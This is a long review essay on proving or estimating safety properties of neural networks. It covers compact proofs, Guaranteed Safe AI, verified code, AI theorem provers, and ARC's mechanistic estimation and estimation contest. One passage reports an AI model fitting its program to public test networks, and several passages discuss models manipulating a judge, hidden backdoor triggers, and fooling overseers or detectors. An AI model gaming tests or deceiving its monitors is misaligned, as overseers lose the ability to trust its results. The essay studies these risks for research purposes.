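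*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) puts the prover inside a larger design with three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without the world model, people can only prove things about how outputs depend on inputs, not whether the effects of those outputs are harmful.

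Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attempts to make the system fail are at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can follow. The accuracy bounds for max-of-K networks reach level 9, but the statement they prove has no safety content. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guarantees at the top of the scale take much specialised labour even for simple software. They hoped that an AI system could supply that labour without being dangerous if it learned only mathematics and computer science and could do nothing except add theorems to a library.

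### Proofs about the weights as they are

Alignment conjectures fit most naturally with the proposal that leaves the network unchanged. After a developer finishes training, somebody writes a statement about the weights, and a prover looks for a proof or a counterexample. If it finds a proof, the guarantee covers the same model that people will use.

For a proof in Gross's two-part form, the prover would have to produce both the program and the theorem. Gross thought that crosscoders could automate much of this, because a trained crosscoder already lists which features are active on each input. The proof would then have to bound how far the crosscoder's description is from the real activations and how much the features affect one another. He admitted that the result might need as much computation as brute force.

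He does not expect this proposal to work for deployed models that weren't trained to be more interpretable. When Filan asked about GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, he said that any non-vacuous proof would basically consist of running the model on every input except a few near-duplicates. Some designs are a little easier. DeepSeek-V3 has between 600 and 700 billion weights but uses only around 40 billion at a time, so a proof about it should be about as long as one for a 40-billion-weight model, which is still hopelessly long.

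The conversation took place in early 2025, and provers have improved enormously since. But Gross was pessimistic mainly because of the noise that causes structureless error, rather than the skill of provers. A better prover will find a short proof sooner if there is one, but it can't help with a network for which every proof is long.

### Changing the network until a proof exists

Gross is more hopeful if developers are willing to change the model. Some of the noise in a network does nothing, and he was advising projects that try to remove it by further training. Other noise comes from parts of the network that do something important elsewhere, so developers can't just delete it. In those cases, he wants to replace arrangements that happen to work on average with ones that work systematically.

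Gross's example is a set of random directions in a high-dimensional space. Suppose a network represents 2,048 features as random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Almost all pairs will be nearly perpendicular, so the features hardly interfere with one another, but the obvious way to prove this is to check all 2.1 million pairs. According to Gross, proving it much faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

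Suppose that half of the directions are the coordinate axes and the other half are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. Scaled to length 1, each row has entries of +1/32 or −1/32. Two axes don't overlap, nor do two rows, and the overlap between an axis and a row is always +1/32 or −1/32. These three cases cover all 2.1 million pairs, so the proof is complete. A trained network would have to be pushed towards a pattern like this without losing what it has learned, which is much harder than writing the pattern down.

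Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up in this way, but he expects it to take a lot of work and thinks developers would do it only where the stakes are extremely high. A later section describes experiments to test how much retraining helps. The proposal also can't be used to audit a model that is already deployed, because the proof applies to the altered network and would not reveal a backdoor in the original.

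### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy in a provably safe world will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of networks look too messy to verify. They argue that little would be lost by replacing them. Networks are good at learning because developers can improve the weights gradually by following the slope of the error, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no slope to follow. After training, the network is just one way of running an algorithm, and ordinary code may run it equally well. AI would therefore discover the algorithm, write it as code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would still control the specification, with AI assistance.

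In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio inventing a new way of flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

The model could write the code itself from what it knows, or a second AI system could use mechanistic interpretability to extract the algorithm from the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that a model might need human-level general intelligence to explain itself, in which case the method would arrive too late. In the talk, Tegmark conjectures that the share of its knowledge a system can export grows with its intelligence. His only support for this is an analogy with cats, which can't code, and people, who can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. Even if he is right, the method would work worst on the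 systems that exist before superintelligence, so developers would need another approach for that period.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the code would be manageable. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. Likewise, it may be easier to model a capable system's environment than to write out the system's behaviour in a form that people can interpret. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by domain.

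Whether this proposal needs alignment conjectures depends on the code's task. If the task has a specification, such as "return the same list in ascending order", the network is only a source of ideas and nobody has to prove anything about its weights. A task like "give helpful advice" has no specification, and the network's own behaviour may be the best description of it. The code would then have to match the network, and the claim that it does is again a statement about weights, probably a false one, as with the two image classifiers.

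Gross agrees that anyone who wants guarantees should usually prove things about an AI system's output rather than the system itself. A general model could write a small program for a critical task, and the program would take less compute to run and be far easier to verify. If the messy system itself needs a guarantee, he would first fine-tune and simplify it, then have AI build a new version from scratch on the same principles. Filan objected that airports still employ air traffic controllers and planes still have pilots, apparently because nobody can write a program that does their jobs as well. Gross replied that he might be failing to imagine how powerful proof systems will become, but he accepted that some high-stakes tasks may need the messy system.

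In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how well language models could write verified code. They call this vericoding, unlike "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves anything about it. They gave nine models five attempts at most tasks and returned the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
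|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark's talk quotes the right-hand figures as the success rates. The models wrote the programs easily but struggled with the proofs, and longer solutions failed more often. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for one model and 96% for all models combined. Current models would presumably do better, since these are a year old, but the typical task had a solution of under 100 lines. Gross estimated that verified software has traditionally needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of program, so the 30 million lines of Linux would need between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof. He thinks that is affordable if machines write the proofs.

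### How good AI provers had become by late 2026

In early 2025, Gross predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Bursuc and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which works in Lean, then solved five of the six problems together with a geometry program. Within another year, the most advanced systems had moved from competition problems to research.

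In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and the company acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Six months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People wrote them up with the model's help, and OpenAI addressed the earlier difficulty by having the model translate each one into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry" placeholders, so the checker had verified every step.

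Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The company's next release, on 6 October, was more informative. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, produced after OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

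Only part of this collection has formal proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts verified in Lean two days after the release, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formalisation. The figures differ because a family can contain several manuscripts. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error, and revised fourteen more. A model that can solve open problems still makes the kind of mistake that formal checking is meant to catch.

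More results followed on 26 October, including a claimed proof that the theory describing the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. The objection that AI systems cannot find difficult proofs or write them in Lean therefore no longer holds. However, OpenAI's August results came from a version of its next major general-purpose model, not from the narrow, harmless prover that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind.

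### What carries over to trained weights

The August results and the proofs about small networks are difficult in different ways. Settling an open conjecture takes a new idea, whereas a proof about weights is mostly arithmetic. Gross told Filan that essentially all of such a proof deals with annoying error terms.

Proofs about weights are in some ways like proofs about software, which Gross describes as much longer and more tedious than Olympiad proofs but also shallower. Most of the work is case analysis, and the most interesting step is often finding a property that stays true each time a loop repeats. In early 2025, he thought frontier models could basically write such proofs if given a few examples and the proof assistant's error messages. The remaining obstacles were mostly engineering, along with a shortage of training data. A proof also has to be exactly right, unlike a program, which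 often still works with a small mistake.

But a proof about weights requires choosing what to approximate and how coarsely, which software proofs rarely require. A prover would have to invent methods like the row-difference bound, which kept errors small in the shorter max-of-K proofs. This work may suit machines quite well. An open conjecture gives a prover little feedback before the proof is complete, but a program that computes a bound returns a number each time it runs, so the prover can see at once whether a change helped. None of OpenAI's ten August problems was of this kind.

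The closest evidence comes from the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues based on NumPy, a library for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, which is also most of what a neural network does. Between them, the nine models solved 7.6% of these 603 tasks, compared with 26.8% of Lean tasks overall. The researchers attribute the low rate to a Lean feature that was too new for the models to have learned, and the result predates the provers that solved open problems. It is therefore only a reason to be cautious about assuming that skill in pure mathematics transfers to statements about trained weights.

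Success rates also mean different things in the two settings, because OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish only the good results, while a developer needs a proof of one particular statement about one particular model. If the prover fails on that statement, solving a hundred other problems does not meet the developer's need.

The proof checker may also be a bottleneck. In theory, checking time is proportional to the length of the proof, but in real proof assistants it often grows much faster. In his doctoral work, Gross encountered a verification that would have taken over 4,000 millennia. He attributes the slowness to the software, because the time depended on irrelevant things such as how many hypotheses the assistant was tracking at once. He guessed that at most two performance engineers had worked on Coq, a proof assistant about 40 years old, so large improvements should be possible.

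With the two-part form, Lean can check the general theorem once, and the program that computes the bound can then run at full speed outside Lean. This requires trusting the compiler and the hardware too. With TorchLean, a prover could start on the general theorem today, and I expect proving it to take little work soon. The mathematical breakthroughs provide the least evidence for provers' ability to find a program whose bounds are not vacuous.

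### Whether a proof of a weak statement would still teach us something

A prover needs a statement, and nobody has a formula for "safe". Gross thinks this is less of a problem than it seems. In his proposal, the statement to prove is that, for every input up to some length in tokens, a second model acting as judge never labels the model's output dangerous, as it should if the output were a recipe for a bomb. This is a poor definition of safety because the judge makes mistakes. But Gross argues that a sufficiently compact proof would reveal which parts of the model determine the judge's answer, and he hopes that the same parts determine whether the model is really safe. His argument relies on the idea that an explanation much shorter than the list of cases it covers has probably captured something that holds in other cases too.

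Filan raised two difficulties. A model might fail catastrophically on some rare input, and its outputs might look good without being good. Gross's answer to the first is to make the statement cover all rare inputs, which works only if it allows no exceptions. He replied to the second that a reader of the proof would learn why the outputs look good. The reason might be that they are good, or that the model has found a way to manipulate whoever is judging.

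Gross also gives an example of a weak property that rules out a lot. Suppose somebody proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code on the machine could also make it print, so the proof shows that no such attack exists. This works because the serious failure would make the weak property false. But a model that deceives the judge still satisfies the statement about the judge's approval, so the theorem alone rules out very little, and all the reassurance has to come from understanding the proof.

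Filan also objected that he might read a machine-found proof and feel no wiser. Gross replied that the proof would still settle whether a short explanation exists. The remaining problem, he said, would be translating the mathematics into terms the reader can understand. He is optimistic about solving it if the proof is compact enough, though it might have to be very compact. He added that people might also need to separate the part about an idealised model from the part that bounds how far the real model is from it.

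A proof can provide a guarantee without anyone reading it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people only have to understand the short program that checks them. But this assumes that the statement expresses what people want. Gross's argument is meant for cases where it doesn't, and an unreadable proof is of little use in those cases.

Reports differ on how easy AI-written mathematics is to understand. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected on Planet Musings (2026), describes most of OpenAI's October papers as long, technical and extremely difficult to read, and doubts that there are enough experts to shorten them all. On the same site, an anonymous early-career mathematician reports that GPT does a phenomenal job of explaining proofs step by step. The mathematician's report supports Gross's view that the problem is one of translation,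 although an explanation from the untrusted system would also need checking.

A proof that is compact in Gross's sense is also not necessarily readable. Even the cubic proof for max-of-four takes about 33 million operations to check, so a person can read only the program and the theorem behind it. The permutation proofs come closest to the separation that Gross wants, but only because researchers already had a good description of the idealised network.

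## The case for calculated estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues came to suspect that arguments about what typically happens should replace worst-case proofs. ARC has built its research programme on that idea. Its researchers still want precise statements about weights, for example that a model's rate of catastrophic outputs on some distribution of inputs is below one in a billion. But they think provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable, so they would calculate an estimate of the rate from the weights instead. By late 2026 they could do this well for wide networks with random weights, but had only partial results for trained ones.

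### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC sees the structureless error that weakened the max-of-K bounds as an instance of a more general difficulty in proving a lack of structure. For example, each digit seems to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. Most people would still bet on it, because if we treat the digits as random, the best guess for the share of zeros is 1/10.

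ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It yields a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out so far, with no other structure presumed. Take the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with random inputs. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if the brackets are presumed unrelated, the estimate is that the circuit outputs TRUE on 1/16 of inputs. Once somebody points out that x₂ appears in both brackets, the estimate rises to the correct value of 1/8, because only three inputs have to be true. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching for structure so thoroughly that little remains to find.

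A calculated estimate avoids structureless error by treating the signs of the leftover terms as coin flips, so most of the terms should cancel. If the signs agree for a reason nobody has noticed, the estimate is wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds into a later curve detector, they assume no third neuron cancels the signal unless they have seen one. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would have to rule out every such neuron.

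Gabriel Wu tried the approach at ARC on the max-of-K model. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, which guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% for networks that are right 99.92% of the time, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds, as one would expect if the error terms behave like noise. The researchers could check the estimates because these networks are small enough to run on every input, but with a large model they would have to trust the method.

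### Surprise accounting

Anyone searching for explanations needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Compact proofs have two scores, their length and the tightness of the bound. ARC proposes a single score in bits, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

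The first term counts how many things in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves each receive all eight inputs and pass them through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered along the connections. A final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are. ARC explains this in four stages:

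| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the output for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs carries one bit. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one bit. But an OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time, so each output then carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

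The next stage compares matching connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each matching pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. The first gates in the two halves therefore receive exactly opposite signals, with a correlation of −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation, because nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates. Matching gates of different types preserve the correlation, while those of the same type remove it on average. By the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The explanation is now 15 bits longer, one for each matching pair.

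The last stage uses the fact that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other, which takes seven bits to specify for the seven pairs. By De Morgan's laws, one half is therefore the negation of the other. Either a claim or its negation is always true, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

ARC's author built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating a copy of it, so he knows there is almost certainly nothing more to find. Usually nobody has this information, so ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

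The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but the best explanation is not always a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling function whose output looks random), ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. If a network has memorised some facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table.

ARC would like to find explanations automatically, by adjusting their free parameters step by step to reduce total surprise. However, a search guided by this score might not keep the pattern of NOT gates. The pattern is an essential part of the full answer, but on its own it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits (third row of the table).

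### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has had the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Knowing the network's structure can help, as in ARC's example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Suppose the catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. Then we can estimate the catastrophe's probability by taking about a million samples for each condition and multiplying the three probabilities.

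The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that something similar is always possible. It says that every network architecture has an estimator G, and that every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, no longer than θ up to a constant factor. Given π, the estimator has to meet three conditions for every number of samples n:

1. It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on n inputs.
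2. Its squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by n, which is what sampling achieves on average.
3. It is mechanistic.

As it stands, this has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, the context, which π cannot depend on. The estimator now has to predict the average output for a random c, and its error only has to be small on average over c:

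E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/n) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

"Mechanistic" means, roughly, that the estimator never extrapolates from inputs it has tried to inputs it has not. Suppose there is a simple argument for expecting a network with n-bit inputs to output 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each of those hundred inputs and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest. ARC thinks that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

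ARC uses a circuit with 100 input bits to explain how such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. The circuit's average output is 0.49, although a simple argument predicts 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC reasons that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause, which can be described in π. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If π identifies those bits, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it only has time for 512, it assumes that half of the rest output 1, and its estimate is only slightly more accurate than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that the method can match sampling in general, but expects it to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

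The principle is a class-level conjecture, since it covers every architecture and every setting of the weights. Proving it would establish that a certain kind of tool exists, but not whether any particular model is safe. The principle is not yet a formal statement, because nobody has defined "mechanistic". Without that condition it would be almost trivial, since random sampling satisfies the other two conditions on average. For a particular architecture, however, people can check whether a proposed estimator does at least as well as sampling and argue separately about whether it is mechanistic.

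A useful explanation must also be one that people can find. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm tracks training and builds π in about the same time as training takes. A model would cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

ARC also tried to strengthen the principle. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n for n samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so sampling has infinite "cumulative squared error". ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this quantity finite, which would be a modest but definite improvement on sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture holds for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.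 But it is false in general, because an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample as part of a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, under which mechanistic estimators need only match sampling.

### From one neuron to many layers

The simplest mechanistic estimate concerns a single neuron. Let x follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ReLU(x) is then an integral with a known value:

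∫ x · e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, for x from 0 to ∞.

This takes no samples. The variance of ReLU(x) is about 0.341, so sampling would need around 340,000 random inputs to get within a typical error of 0.001.

With a second layer, the calculation has to approximate. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and both standard normal. The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it followed a normal distribution, y would average 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference is not normally distributed. It is exactly zero whenever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

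Such errors can be corrected using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance if two variables are involved. The higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In the example, the third cumulant of the difference is zero by symmetry, and the standard correction for the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. Further terms can bring it even closer to the true value.

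Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, applies this to a whole network. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. It replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well, because there are exact rules for the cumulants of sums and products.

The method suits wide networks with random weights. Each neuron in such a network adds up hundreds of small contributions, and these sums are close to normally distributed, so the corrections are small. The computation they require grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs and 17 million triples to track, so the algorithm tracks higher orders only when the alternative, sampling, would also take a lot of computation.

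### The result for wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its main result so far in May 2026. The result, described in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, concerns estimating the average output of networks that consist only of layers of ReLU neurons (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). The weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, and each run takes about n² operations in a network of width n. ARC's algorithm needs a factor of n less computation. This holds for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, so for any given depth the algorithm is more efficient than sampling once the network is wide enough, though the theorem does not give the required width.

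ARC therefore also ran experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise the code.

The algorithm did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling N inputs, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N.

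These results are weak evidence about real models, because random networks have not learned anything. ARC compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

### A contest on deeper networks

ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper. It set up a public contest to improve them with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random MLP and had to estimate its average activations within a fixed compute budget. The organisers compared the estimates for the last layer with reference values from a very large number of samples. AIcrowd allowed any method, including plain sampling, and improved the scores of programs that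 used less than the full budget.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these specifications:

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

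The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. But when the organisers opened Phase 2, they reported that the best methods in Phase 1 had tended to be variations of sampling. They made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This changed the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's own experiments. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026, with winners due on 15 November.

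Entrants' write-ups give more detail, though nobody has reviewed them and AI models helped write several. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) gives the fullest overview. It covers the public leaderboard at the end of Phase 1, when the organisers had removed two top entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain, but had not yet announced results on unseen networks.

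The strongest published entries replaced random inputs with about 66,000 inputs arranged in opposite pairs and spread very evenly over all directions. In one team's comparison, ordinary random inputs gave nearly three times the squared error. An entrant also claims to have proved that no other fixed set of this size with non-negative weights could do noticeably better, at least in an idealised model of very wide networks.

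The same team, Team Puffi, entered what seems to be the best mechanistic method of Phase 1. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm, but still about eight times that of sampling with the evenly spread inputs. ARC's algorithm therefore had around 35 times the error of the best kind of sampling. The team also combined the two approaches by calculating the first nine layers mechanistically and using the result to correct the sampled average, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

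*Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) examines why ARC's method fails at this depth. Henry, who also wrote the census, tested the second-order version and found about 39 times the squared error of his own sampling entry. When he gave the algorithm the true means and covariances of one layer, it estimated the next layer more accurately than his sampling entry did, but errors grew about fiftyfold when he chained all 32 steps together.

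The errors also partly cancelled one another. When Henry reset the covariances to their true values after every layer but left the means alone, the final estimate got worse. Improving such estimates one component at a time is therefore difficult, because correcting one error can leave another uncancelled. Henry eventually reduced the error about eightfold by fitting corrections to the algorithm's own drifting estimates. A proved bound can be loose, but errors like these would not make it false.

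The contest was also an experiment in using AI models for research, and ARC encouraged entrants to use them as much as they liked. Henry had Claude propose experiments, write the code and draft the report, while he directed the work and reviewed the results. Another entrant left almost all the research to AI models, then discovered that one of them had fitted its program to the public test networks. He banned this kind of fitting and kept a list of 69 failed ideas, which may be more useful to others than his entry.

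The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. ARC says it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by language models, so it has not changed its goal in response to the leaderboard. The contest does not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good estimator exists. But it does show that the known mechanistic methods do worse than sampling once networks are deep and narrow enough, even when the networks have no learned structure.

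### Rare outputs and training against an estimate

Sampling works best for estimating an average over ordinary inputs, but ARC cares more about events that sampling would miss. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied such events in small transformer language models. They estimated how often a model gives a particular token the highest score on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution, and chose tokens for which this almost never happens.

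"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method for estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. That is a mixed result for ARC, because importance sampling has to find examples of the rare output, and a well-hidden trigger may be impossible to find.

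ARC gives the extreme case of a model that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. No search for inputs will find this trigger. ARC would still like to train the behaviour out of the model, so it needs an estimator that can handle distributions nobody knows how to sample from.

The training plan relies on the catastrophe detector from ARC's definition of the catastrophe rate. One process adjusts the input distribution to maximize the estimated catastrophe rate, while another adjusts the model to minimize it. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, but it can learn only from failures that somebody has found. With a good mechanistic estimate, training could reduce the probability of a catastrophe that has not occurred in any sample.

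So far ARC has demonstrated only a small part of this. It trained an MLP the size of its random networks to imitate another of a different width. The training minimised a calculated estimate of the difference between the two, without running either. The result was no better than ordinary training, but it showed that the estimates are smooth enough to train against. A model trained this way can lower its score by exploiting whatever the estimator overlooks, so ARC's plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained against it.

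### Objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi's 2025 series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* sets out his doubts about the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, an ARC researcher points out that much of what ARC now considers central came after that series, including most of the work on matching sampling. He also openly acknowledges what is missing.

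ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". In its place, the researcher offers the working rule about unseen behaviour and applies it to every part of a network. Under this rule, an estimator cannot assume that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on a hundred samples, even if the samples came from a calculated description of an earlier layer. He also suggests breaking a model into pieces too simple to be deceptive and unable to conspire with one another. These descriptions are enough to guide his colleagues, but they would not settle a dispute over a borderline method. This mattered in the contest, where some of the best entries mixed calculation with sampling.

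Going from random to trained networks is a bigger step. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and there are far too many to track. ARC wants to include advice in the explanation about which ones matter and update it with every training step. It has made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. But trained networks are hard to estimate even when tiny, like those in ARC's AlgZoo collection.

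ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is based on its belief that every surprising behaviour has a structural reason. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about how to encode and use such structure. He thinks finding good toy examples would be major progress, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

The advice also has to come from a trustworthy source. The estimator in ARC's scheme does not check the advice, so false advice can produce a false estimate, whereas a wrong interpretation in a compact proof only weakens the bound. ARC accepts this risk because the advice would come from an algorithm that monitors training, with a guarantee that holds on average over the randomness of training. Requiring the estimator to verify the advice could multiply its running time by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to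 be feasible. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would therefore have much less information to work with.

Real inputs cause another problem, since nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Analysing the weights will not show how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC argues that sampling is acceptable here because, although training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, nothing has shaped users' questions that way, apart from possible data poisoning. The estimator could learn the distribution of inputs from samples and then calculate mechanistically what the model does with them. ARC has spent little time on how this would work in practice.

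Finally, even a perfect estimate is only as good as the detector. A model smarter than the detector could produce a catastrophic output that looks fine, and the estimated rate would stay low. Gross hoped that people would notice this kind of trick by reading a compact proof, but ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC hopes instead to flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's researcher reports that nobody has yet stated this idea as a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly set aside for now.

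## The case that proofs about real models are infeasible or beside the point

ARC calls proofs about large networks unworkable but has a substitute in mind, whereas other sceptics offer none. Some of these sceptics argue that nobody will ever prove anything useful about a model of realistic size. Others argue that such a proof would hardly matter, because it would concern a mathematical function, while harm also depends on the users, software and hardware around the model.

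### Why verifying a ReLU network is hard

Case splitting can double the number of cases with every ReLU, but that only shows that one method is slow. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues proved that any method that quickly verifies every ReLU network could also be used to quickly solve every puzzle of a kind called 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly for all puzzles. Such a method would also make many other problems easy.

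One way to turn a puzzle into a network needs only a single layer of ReLUs. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

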